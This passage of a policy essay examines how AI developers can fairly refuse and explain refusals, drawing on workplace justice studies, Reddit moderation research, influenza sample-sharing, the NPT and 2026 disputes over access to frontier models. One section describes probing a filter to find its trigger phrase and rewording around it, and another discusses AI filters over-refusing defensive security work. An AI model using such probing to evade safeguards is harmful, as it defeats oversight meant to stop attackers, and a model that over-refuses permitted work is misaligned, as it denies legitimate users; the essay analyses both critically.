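A developer with a fair allocation rule and few exemptions will still refuse many people, some of them by mistake. It must decide how much to tell them and how to correct its mistakes. In the Swedish experiments, a fair procedure did little to make people accept a bad outcome. Research on explanations is more encouraging, and one study measured how much people stole instead of asking whether they would comply.

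### A pay cut at two factories

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied an American manufacturer that had lost two large contracts. To avoid layoffs, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants and left pay unchanged at a third. Greenberg randomly chose one of the two plants to get a full explanation of the cut, and the other got a brief one.

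At the first plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting. The president showed cash-flow charts, expressed regret, promised that everyone, including the president, would take the cut, and answered questions for about an hour. At the other plant, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologise, and offered to take one or two questions before catching a plane.

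Each week, staff from headquarters who did not know what Greenberg expected to find worked out what share of the tools and supplies had gone missing without a legitimate reason. During the pay cut, the share was 8.9% at the plant with the brief explanation, 5.7% at the plant with the full one and 3.7% where pay had not changed. Theft did not differ significantly between the three plants before or after the cut. Compared with the third plant, theft during the cut was 5.2 points higher after the brief explanation and 2.0 points higher after the full one, so the full explanation apparently prevented about 60% of the extra theft. At the plant with the brief explanation, 12 of 52 workers (23%) resigned during the cut, compared with 5% or fewer at the other plants.

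This effect on behaviour is much larger than in the road-policing trials, but the evidence is weak. The study is 36 years old. It had complete data on 143 workers, but only one plant for each condition, so any other difference between the plants could have produced the result. For example, workers at one plant may have been more tolerant of stealing, or less inclined to believe that the cut would end.

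The full explanation also had better evidence, more sympathy, a more senior speaker and far more time for questions than the brief one. The president's promise to share the cut may have mattered too, as Levi's theory of contingent consent would predict. A developer that wrote longer refusal messages but exempted its own staff from the restrictions would copy only part of what the president did.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study in other factories. The nearest thing to a replication is a 1993 laboratory experiment by Greenberg, described in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review. Greenberg paid 102 students fairly or unfairly for a clerical task, and varied how sound the basis for their pay was and how sensitively the experimenter treated them. Students stole most when unfair pay came with unfair treatment. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the factory study, but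 it comes from the same researcher.

*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants, only partly supports Greenberg. Perceived procedural fairness helped predict how much theft employees had observed, but the perceived fairness of their rewards and personal treatment did not. This suggests that treating people considerately matters less than making decisions soundly.

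### A ban on smoking at work

A smoking ban is closer to an AI restriction than a pay cut is, because it takes something away from people for safety. Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, varied how a financial company's 732 clerical workers heard about a smoking ban. The announcements gave more or less information about why the company needed the ban, and showed more or less concern for how it would affect people.

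People accepted the smoking ban more when the announcement gave more information or showed more concern, and more still when it did both. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but a thorough and sensitive announcement increased their acceptance more than that of other groups. Non-smokers accepted the ban equally whichever announcement they heard, although they too recognised which announcements were fairer.

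Non-smokers may have had little room to become more accepting. Even so, the result supports Brockner and Wiesenfeld's view that procedure matters more to people who lose, although the Swedish experiments found no evidence for it. The result also means a developer could easily overlook the benefit of a good explanation. Suppose a filter affects 5% of users, and a better explanation raises their acceptance by one point on a seven-point scale but has no effect on anyone else. The average across all users would then rise by only 0.05 points. To learn whether its explanations work, the developer would have to ask the security engineers and biologists it refuses.

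Greenberg measured acceptance with a questionnaire immediately after the announcement. *Looking Ahead in Times of Uncertainty* (Rodell and Colquitt, 2009) reports that the measure combined employees' opinions of the smoking ban, their commitment to the employer, and their intentions to comply and stay in the job. It did not record whether they later complied.

Rodell and Colquitt studied a later smoking ban at an American hospital. They surveyed employees three weeks before the ban began and three months after, and asked a relative or close friend of each employee to rate how strongly the employee supported it. Employees who felt their supervisor had treated them respectfully were more supportive. Those who thought their supervisor was fair before the ban also tended to say afterwards that the supervisor had explained it well. When a developer refuses people a capability, they may likewise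 judge its explanation partly by the developer's reputation.

This second study was correlational, and only 113 employees provided complete data. Rodell and Colquitt also mention earlier research on organisational change in which fair handling had no significant overall effect on what employees did to support the change.

### Explanations that make things worse

Many other studies have tested explanations, mostly in workplaces and laboratories. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The effects were larger when the outcome was unfavourable.

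Excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse admits that a decision is bad for someone but denies responsibility for it, as when a developer tells customers that the government ordered a restriction. A justification accepts responsibility and defends the decision, for example by pointing to the danger of cyberattacks. However, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, describe a study in which participants imagined that a manager had denied their request. When the manager blamed others, participants found him more likeable but a weaker leader. A false excuse would also do harm once people discovered the truth.

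An explanation that gives no real reason can be worse than no explanation. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report an experiment in which some people received bad news with a polite message or an apology but no substantive reason. They thought the decision less fair, and suspected manipulation more, than people who received no message. In another experiment, an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy had a similar effect on observers. A filter that attaches the same courteous sentence to every refusal could therefore annoy people more than a bare error code.

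### Removed posts on Reddit

Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit remove about a fifth of all posts. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Most Reddit communities don't notify users of removals, so some users invented theories about how moderation worked, which reinforced their resentment. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again.

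These are correlations. Moderators who explain their decisions may also make better ones, and people who read the rules may already be more reasonable. Posting again also doesn't show compliance, since determined trolls do it too.

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver used 32 million Reddit posts to link explanations for removals with users' later posts and removals, and concluded that educating users could improve online communities. The University of Florida describes another Reddit study in which users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines.

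This last result comes closest to measuring compliance, but it may not involve legitimacy. Someone who learns that a community bans personal questions can avoid accidentally asking another. The hospital engineer usually knows what the developer forbids, so an explanation would help the developer only if it persuaded the engineer to respect the rule.

Explanations may also influence people who see them given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) analysed 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities and found that users who had seen somebody else receive an explanation went on to post and interact more than similar users who had not. Matching users in this way removes some differences between the groups, but only random assignment would deal with those that the researchers could not observe. A developer could similarly publish anonymised examples of refusals with the reasons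 for them.

The experimental evidence that explanations help comes mainly from workplaces and laboratories, and most of it concerns attitudes rather than behaviour. Studies of online platforms cover far more people and include real behaviour, but it is much less certain that explanations caused the differences they found.

### Why most people refused may be innocent

A filter that rarely makes mistakes can still block mostly innocent people, because so few users are malicious. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 1,000,000 users are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. It blocks 950 malicious users and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the people it blocks are legitimate users.

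If *m* is the malicious share of users, *d* the share of them that the filter catches and *f* the share of legitimate users that it wrongly blocks, the innocent share of those blocked is

*f*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *m*) + *dm*].

The table shows how the results change with different numbers. In the last two rows, an identity check first turns away 90% of the malicious users and none of the legitimate ones.

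| Safeguards | Malicious users who get through | Legitimate users blocked by the filter | Innocent share of those the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Filter that catches 99% of malicious users | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 51% |
| Identity check, then original filter | 5 | 9,990 | 99% |
| Identity check, then looser filter | 20 | 999 | 93% |

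Catching more malicious users barely changes the share of blocked users who are innocent. Reducing false alarms lowers that share substantially, but even after a tenfold reduction, about half of those blocked are innocent.

If the developer adds the identity check but keeps the original filter, the innocent share rises to 99%, because most of the malicious users have already gone. The check is useful because it lets the developer loosen the filter. The looser filter in the last row catches 80% of the remaining malicious users and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Together, the check and the looser filter let fewer malicious users through than the original filter alone, and block a tenth as many legitimate users.

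Identity checks also turn away some legitimate users. If this one rejected 2% of them, it would exclude 19,980 people, twice as many as the original filter blocked. Developers can reduce that number by checking only people who ask for the restricted functions.

An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 20,000 of the legitimate users work in security and account for 8,000 of the 9,990 wrongful blocks, the filter blocks 40% of security workers and only 0.2% of other legitimate users. The refusals that network defenders received in *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggest that real errors are similarly concentrated.

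A developer should therefore write refusal messages for readers who are probably innocent, and should expect most complaints about wrongful refusals to be justified. The filter may still be a good idea, since one of the 950 malicious users might have shut down a hospital.

### A procedure for refusals

Suppose the hospital engineer asks a model whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the server that controls the hospital's drug pumps, and a filter blocks the question. The system first needs to show her a notice that a safeguard stopped the answer. Otherwise she may conclude that the model lacks the information or, if a weaker model replies instead, that its answer is the best available.

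The notice should include a reason, for example, that the developer helps only vetted users with working exploits. It should also make clear whether the problem was the user's question or her account, because she can rephrase a question but can't fix a mistaken account flag herself.

She then needs a way to reach someone who did not make the original decision and can reverse it. The evidence that speed makes decisions seem fairer is mixed. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe one study in which academic authors thought editors' decisions were fairer when they came sooner, and another in which customers' satisfaction with a company's explanation did not depend on how quickly it actually replied. The practical case for a deadline is stronger, because attackers won't wait for the developer to answer. A developer could promise a decision within one working day to people responding to an attack, and within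 two weeks to everyone else.

Appeals take reviewers' time and let some malicious users regain access. In the earlier example, suppose half of the 10,940 blocked users appeal, in the same proportion among malicious and legitimate users. At 15 minutes each, the 5,470 appeals would take about 1,370 hours, or a week's work for 34 reviewers. If reviewers restore access to 90% of the legitimate appellants and mistakenly to 10% of the malicious ones, about 4,500 legitimate users and 48 malicious users get their access back. This nearly doubles the number of malicious users with access. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer might accept slower reviews and ask for stronger proof.

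When an appeal succeeds, the developer should put the person where she would have been without the mistake. That includes removing the flag from her account, so that the filter doesn't block the same question again, and restoring any place she lost in a queue or lottery.

Finally, the developer should publish how often its refusals are wrong. Appeals alone can't show this, since many people who are wrongly refused will go elsewhere. By examining a random sample of 400 refusals, reviewers could estimate the innocent share in this example to within about three percentage points, provided they could tell who was innocent. Separate figures for security and biology would show whether one profession had a high error rate despite a low average. They would also give users some evidence to go with the developer's explanation, as the president's charts did for the factory workers.

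### Giving reasons without giving away safeguards

Giving a precise reason for a refusal can help people evade the filter. If a developer tells users that the word "payload" triggered a block, honest engineers and criminals alike can reword their requests to avoid it.

Keeping the trigger for a refusal secret gives a simple filter only limited protection. Suppose one of 16 phrases in a prompt triggers the block. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded can find the phrase in four attempts by testing half of the remaining candidates each time, so naming it would save the attacker only those four attempts. A filter that judges a whole conversation is harder to probe, but with either kind of filter, secrecy works best when the developer also watches for repeated attempts.

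A developer can usually give a helpful reason for a refusal without revealing the exact words, scores or thresholds that triggered it. An attacker learns nothing new from a message that repeats a published rule and links to the application for vetted access.

Failed applications are harder to explain. A developer can safely tell an applicant that her passport photograph was blurred, but perhaps not that her payment card matched one used by a criminal group, because a real member of the group would then change cards. Yet the match might be wrong, and she can't dispute it if she doesn't know about it. A different reviewer who can see the confidential evidence should therefore recheck it, and an outside auditor should examine a sample of these cases. The applicant would then not have to rely only on the person who refused her, though she would still have to trust the reviewer and the auditor.

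### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI has slightly relaxed its identity verification rules for applicants to its Daybreak programme. In August 2026, it stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November, it allowed another attempt if the verification system offered one. Support staff still can't override a decision or describe the checks behind it, so an applicant who isn't offered another attempt has no stated way to appeal to someone who could change the result.

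People who already have access get more help when a filter blocks a particular request. Since at least June, OpenAI has invited them to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards block, and to include the exact message and a short description of the task. The table compares OpenAI's current arrangements with the procedure above.

| Step | What OpenAI offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Messages about blocked or rerouted requests and failed verification | No stated notice for users whom OpenAI flags as high risk |
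| Reason | Specific reasons for problems with a plan or security settings | No details of the checks behind a failed verification |
| Human review | Support staff take reports of wrongly blocked requests | No power to override verification decisions, and no stated deadline |
| Restoration | A chance to reapply in some cases | No guarantee, even after OpenAI's own mistake |
| Error rates | A statement that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol | No figures in the safety overview |

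OpenAI explains its decisions most specifically when the explanation would be of little use to an attacker. For example, a user who loses access because she has no suitable hardware security key can find out what is wrong and fix it, although she may then have to verify her identity again. This is a reasonable way to decide what to disclose, but it gives the least information to the people with the most serious disputes.

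The lack of notice matters more with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Telling a real attacker about the flag might prompt them to open a new account. But a penetration tester flagged by mistake could spend weeks rewording harmless questions without realising that the problem is her account. OpenAI could delay the notice until it has finished investigating.

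Anthropic does better at notifying ordinary users. It tells them when Fable 5's filter has sent their request to a weaker model. The weaker model's reply resembles the partial answers that people resented least in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. For firms that apply to its Red Team tier, Anthropic has published the credentials it requires and a two-week target for the first decision, but a refused firm also needs a deadline for correcting a mistake.

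In the summer, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue users whom the fault had affected. It apologised, writing "This was our error," and asked them to reapply under the current requirements, but it did not promise to restore their access. If the fault had let in people who had never passed a proper check, OpenAI had good reason to act quickly. But the affected users had to repeat the process because of an error they had not made. OpenAI could have reviewed their cases first, given each user a decision date, and let those who had already passed a sound check keep their access in the meantime.

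## Restricting access across borders

An engineer whose application is rejected can at least ask for a review, but a country denied access by a foreign government or company usually has nowhere to appeal. It may, however, control something the other side needs. Indonesia was in that position in 2006, and its response is the clearest case of an unfair allocation damaging a safety system.

### Indonesia's H5N1 samples

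For about half a century, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated. The laboratories used them to track new strains and prepare vaccines. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had hit the country hard.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's decision to withhold virus samples to an Australian company's development of a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia argued that poor countries gave samples away and then couldn't afford the patented products that companies in rich countries made from them. The American Society of International Law quotes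 an Indonesian complaint that "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die".

Indonesia's grievance was partly about not being asked for consent, but mostly about who would get the vaccine. In February 2007, Indonesia agreed in a joint statement with WHO to resume sharing. In March, the United States and Japan promised $18 million to six developing countries for vaccine production and a stockpile, but the dispute continued. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing in September. A WHO meeting in November failed to reach a solution, although CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* notes that, by Indonesia's account, the meeting acknowledged a "breakdown of trust".

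A government could have done all this without feeling wronged, simply because the samples gave it bargaining power. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues (2008) presented Indonesia's case as one of sovereignty, transparency and equity, and wrote that most developing countries supported it. But those countries also stood to gain from cheaper vaccines. The difference may not matter much to somebody designing a restriction, because a guaranteed share of the vaccine would satisfy a government with either motive.

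It is also unclear whether Indonesia broke any rule. The international health regulations in force when the dispute began did not cover influenza. A revised version took effect in June 2007 and required countries to give WHO "public health information" about possible emergencies. The United States said this included virus samples, while others read "information" to mean only facts. Fidler doubted Indonesia's legal argument, which drew on a treaty on biological diversity. That treaty protects natural resources that countries have cared for, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

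Winning the legal argument would not have gotten WHO any samples, because it depended on countries' voluntary help. Without Indonesia's samples, WHO's laboratories were less able to follow the virus and refine diagnostic tests. No H5N1 pandemic followed, so the harm was an increase in risk, which can't be measured in deaths.

### Vaccines in return for samples

In 2011, WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which put sample sharing and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017) describes two standard contracts. One covers samples passed between laboratories in WHO's network. The other covers outsiders, such as vaccine manufacturers, who must promise products or other benefits in return for samples. Companies that use the network also together pay $28 million a year towards preparing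 for a pandemic. A public online register is supposed to record where each sample goes, so a country can see who has received its viruses.

Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, report that 17 vaccine manufacturers have signed contracts promising WHO about 11% of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine. These companies would make about 87% of the world's supply, so they have promised about an eighth of their combined output. In the best case, WHO would get 940 million doses in the first year. It would distribute them according to risk and need, giving priority to developing countries, particularly those the pandemic had already reached.

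The contracts also set when WHO gets its doses. A company that has promised 10% owes WHO 10 of every 100 doses as it makes them, so richer buyers can't take all of the early supply. There were no such contracts during COVID-19, and a year after vaccines became available, only 4% of people in low-income countries had completed a course.

Rawlings and colleagues work for WHO. The promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts are also subject to national export laws, so a government that banned vaccine exports in an emergency could stop the deliveries even if the manufacturer was willing to supply the doses. The 2017 review recommended asking producing countries to commit to allowing the exports, but nine years later Rawlings and colleagues list export restrictions as a key weakness.

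The framework's effect on sharing is less clear than its effect on vaccine supply. Sharing peaked at 370 potentially pandemic viruses in the year to July 2013, then fell. Two years later, recorded shipments from the network's main laboratories were down 71% on the year before. Fewer outbreaks could explain part of the decline, but some countries shared far fewer viruses than they had confirmed human cases. Fairer terms were apparently not enough to keep countries sharing. The explanations the reviewers heard included complicated export procedures, laboratories' belief that a genetic sequence could replace a physical sample, and governments' worries about losing control of their viruses.

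The contracts apply to companies that receive physical samples, but companies can increasingly develop vaccines from published sequences. A company that did so would owe nothing in return.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the same exchange to other dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. Governments have not finished the annex that is supposed to contain the details. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed in November that they were still aiming for May 2027.

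*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable obligations from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms at the earliest stage of research would slow the work and encourage companies to bypass the system. African countries also want the country that provides a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, while the EU prefers to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries again demanded binding contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September.

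Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, objects that controlling access to pathogens gives countries little reliable leverage. A company that one country refuses can often get the pathogen elsewhere, and it may be impractical to prove that a product came from a particular sample. Love would impose the obligations when a company asks to have its product authorised or sold, because that is when governments have real power over it. This may be more useful than Indonesia's strategy to countries that lack AI capabilities. Few of them have anything as valuable to a developer as H5N1 samples were to WHO, but all have some say over what companies sell on their territory.

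### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is unequal by design. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India never joined, and after its 1998 tests the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

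This treaty has survived, which suggests that unfairness did not badly weaken compliance. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn in about 50 years, and that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, but a fairer treaty would not have removed their military reasons for wanting a bomb.

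The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that an openly unequal restriction can last, but its members may still mind the inequality. Many of them have a nuclear-armed ally or never wanted nuclear weapons, and would probably have gone without them even if there were no treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, which reached different results, and examines whether statistics can isolate its effect.

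Resentment is easier to find in the treaty's politics. Scheinman (2021) describes rigid camps, some of which attribute slow disarmament to bad faith and others to relations between the major powers. Members also disagree about whether more disarmament would make other states more willing to tighten the rules. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The dissatisfied states campaigned against the inequality but kept their promise not to build bombs, which fits the earlier estimate that unfairness reduces political support more than it reduces compliance.

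A developer shouldn't count on the same patience. Making weapons-grade uranium or plutonium takes large facilities that inspectors can look for, so both the effort *C* and the chance of detection *p* in the first section's inequality are high. Copying an AI model's weights takes much less effort, and a government that wants a substitute can lawfully download one.

### Three tiers for AI chips

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The top tier of 18 allies could buy them with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries fell in between, with caps on how much computing power each could import.

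The administration had a risk-based reason for the tiers, which was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. But the tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission objected publicly. A Polish buyer might well have asked why chips were more likely to be diverted to China from Poland than from Spain, especially as goods move freely between the two.

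In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. One of the Commerce Department's reasons was that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so the allies' complaints may have been as much a justification as a cause. Because the caps never took effect, the episode doesn't show whether countries in the middle tier would have obeyed them.

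### The directive of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic restricted access by nationality. According to RUSI's commentary, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, such as a British engineer in its San Francisco office. Americans abroad, such as a customer in Dubai, could have kept using the models.

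Nationality alone is a poor measure of risk. The government said it was worried that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak, but an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the directive excluded a close ally's cybersecurity agency as firmly as a hostile country's. The directive was also hard to apply, because a company that sells accounts to businesses often can't tell the nationality of the person using one. Anthropic avoided this problem by suspending access for everyone.

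Foreign and American customers therefore lost the same access for 18 days, and were treated differently only when it returned. On June 30 the government lifted the restrictions and Fable 5 became broadly available again, but Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A French company that defended hospital networks still couldn't use Mythos 5, however good its security was.

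### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already trying to get access when the directive arrived. In April, Politico had asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and published the results.

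The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the difference mainly to technical capacity. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow procedures made it hard to recruit specialists. Giving a dangerous model first to the people best able to test it is defensible, but agencies also learn by testing models, so this rule can keep the same agencies ahead indefinitely.

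Anthropic's relationship with the EU was tense by May. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its own models. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

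| 2026 | Access to Mythos models in Europe |
|---|---|
| April | Britain's institute tests Mythos Preview, while EU bodies have no access |
| Late May | Anthropic proposes access for ENISA |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5 for everyone after the US directive |
| June 30 | Mythos 5 returns, for approved American organisations only |
| Around September | ENISA begins testing Mythos 5, without the newer Mythos 5.1 |

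Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, as Pisonero Hernández explained in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The directive then interrupted the talks. Some of the three-month delay would probably have happened without Washington's involvement, since a developer has good reason to inspect an agency's security before giving it a model that can break into networks.

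ENISA may use the model only for defence. It does not have Mythos 5.1, but an insider told Techzine that the British institute had not received that version either, so this looks less like discrimination.

Withholding a model from the market may also have weakened the EU's legal position. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos there, and that a release would have brought binding obligations. Her claim is disputable because EU guidelines treat even internal use of a model as putting it on the market in some circumstances. If she is right, foreign regulators can demand less access to a model when its developer considers it too dangerous to release.

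### Which responses began before the exclusion

Some of the European and Latin American AI projects announced in 2026 started too early to have been reactions to being denied access.

| Response | First public step | Before Mythos Preview (April 7)? | Before the directive (June 12)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure | Promised in April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model | Announced in February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
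| Commission's threat to use its AI Act powers | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| British "fully sovereign frontier AI model" | Announced by about late June 2026 | No | Unclear |
| EU plan for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform | Reported around September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The Commission's threat is the most likely example of a response to exclusion. Its spokesperson named Mythos, and spoke within about five weeks of a launch that left out EU agencies. The directive could not have caused the threat. It is unclear whether the threat worked, since Anthropic offered ENISA access about two months before the powers took effect, and the Commission later credited "constructive collaboration". Anthropic may have been trying to act before it faced a legal demand, or it may have been expanding Glasswing as planned.

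The evidence that restrictions led governments and companies to build their own models is weaker. The British project brings together defence companies such as BAE Systems and Babcock, yet Britain had better access to Mythos than almost any other foreign country. A government or company may want its own model because it fears losing access later, but it may also want one for jobs, prestige or military use. The EU began planning its infrastructure when European customers could buy every leading American model. The events of 2026 may have made these projects easier to fund and defend, but researchers would have to compare budgets and timetables from before April with later ones to show that.

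Other consequences are still predictions. RUSI's commentary predicts that excluded countries will rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and that poorer countries in particular will grow wary of American closed models. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) considers a pessimistic case in which an open-weight equivalent of Mythos appears within 18 months. Both forecasts are plausible. But countries also choose open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so an increase in their use would not by itself show that people resented the restriction.

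CEPS complains that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company for access to its model, and the US government then blocked access overnight without consulting Europe. Even if an agency eventually gets the model, it has learned not to depend on it.

### What a bargain could offer excluded countries

Some countries will remain excluded for good reasons, for example because their governments attack other countries' hospitals. Many others are excluded because they lack secure facilities or because nobody has yet arranged access for them. A developer and its government could offer these other countries something less than the model itself.

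The most valuable thing a developer could offer excluded countries is probably a share of what the model finds. It could reserve part of its scanning capacity for software those countries nominate, such as the systems their hospitals and power companies use. The influenza contracts suggest setting the share as a percentage and delivering it continuously. If a programme scanned 2,000 software packages a month and reserved 10%, those countries would choose 200 of them, and the number would rise as the programme grew. Each participating country might also need a guaranteed minimum, because otherwise the largest countries would nominate most of the packages.

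Details of an unpatched flaw can show an attacker where to break in, so the developer should report the flaw first to whoever maintains the software. It should tell national agencies once a patch is ready, or sooner if they need to protect a system. It should notify all the participating agencies at the same time. If American agencies heard a month earlier, the others would reasonably suspect that somebody was using the flaw against them.

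Testing rights would address a different grievance, which is that excluded countries have to accept claims about the danger that they cannot check. An agency could have the right to test each new version within, say, 60 days of the first partners receiving it. Without such a term, an agency can spend months negotiating access to one model and start work after its successor has appeared, as ENISA did. Countries with too few specialists could share a regional laboratory. The EU is already moving toward this with a secure testing platform, which ENISA, the Commission and the EU's research centre expect to have ready by the end of 2026.

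A scheduled review would force the people who made a restriction to reconsider it. The influenza framework required a first review by 2016, which found that sharing had declined and that the framework had a gap for genetic sequences. The review didn't close that gap, and governments are still arguing about sequences ten years later. An AI restriction needs a firmer rule, under which a country's exclusion ends on a set date unless the developer or government gives a new, specific reason to continue it. The date should come sooner than it would for vaccines, because a model that has no equal can become ordinary within months.

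Excluded countries would need to offer something too. They could report attacks that used AI, protect any findings they received, and prosecute people who sold stolen access. These duties would give a developer a reason to keep its side of the agreement. But poor countries might struggle to perform them, so help should not depend on how much a country can contribute. WHO's framework, for example, distributes vaccines according to risk and need, including to countries that never supplied a useful virus sample.

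The developer cannot guarantee any of this alone. A contract between Anthropic and ENISA in June would have been as vulnerable to the American directive as WHO's vaccine contracts are to an export ban. RUSI's commentary mentions Microsoft's promise to European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services, but a lawsuit is little help to a network defender who loses access to a model the same evening. The US government would have to join the bargain and agree in advance to exempt defensive testing from sudden export orders, or at least to give notice and let agencies finish urgent work. This would limit its freedom to act quickly, so it would probably insist on an exception for emergencies. That exception should be narrow and expire within days, because otherwise the government could set aside its promise when the excluded countries needed it.

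## Checking whether the restriction is holding

Everyone in such a bargain would want to know whether the restriction still keeps the capability from dangerous users. A developer can count leaked accounts and lost customers, but finding out why people cheated or left is harder, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Ordinary demand and resentment can lead people to do the same thing. The hospital engineer might download another developer's model because she needs an answer by Friday, or because she is angry that a bank got access first. Two earlier American restrictions, on satellite navigation and on encryption, became much less effective as users found substitutes, and in both cases there is some evidence of why users did so.

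### Civilian GPS before 2000

Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the free civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate so that enemies couldn't use its full precision. The National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) put civilian accuracy at 100 metres, compared with 21 metres for American and allied forces and a few other authorised users. Without the degradation, civilian accuracy would have been 10 to 30 metres.

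Civilians corrected the error with ground stations. A station at a precisely surveyed point compares the signals it receives with those it should receive there, and broadcasts the difference. In the simplest version, if the signals place the station 60 metres too far east, nearby receivers shift their own positions 60 metres west. Better versions were accurate to within a metre.

This was substitution, since no rule forbade the corrections. A companion study, the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), concluded that relying on the degradation was a strategy that would "ultimately fail". Two US government agencies, the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration, were themselves helping users overcome the degradation by building correction networks that the Council expected to be more accurate than the undegraded signal. These agencies wanted safer ships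 and aircraft, and had no obvious grievance against the armed forces.

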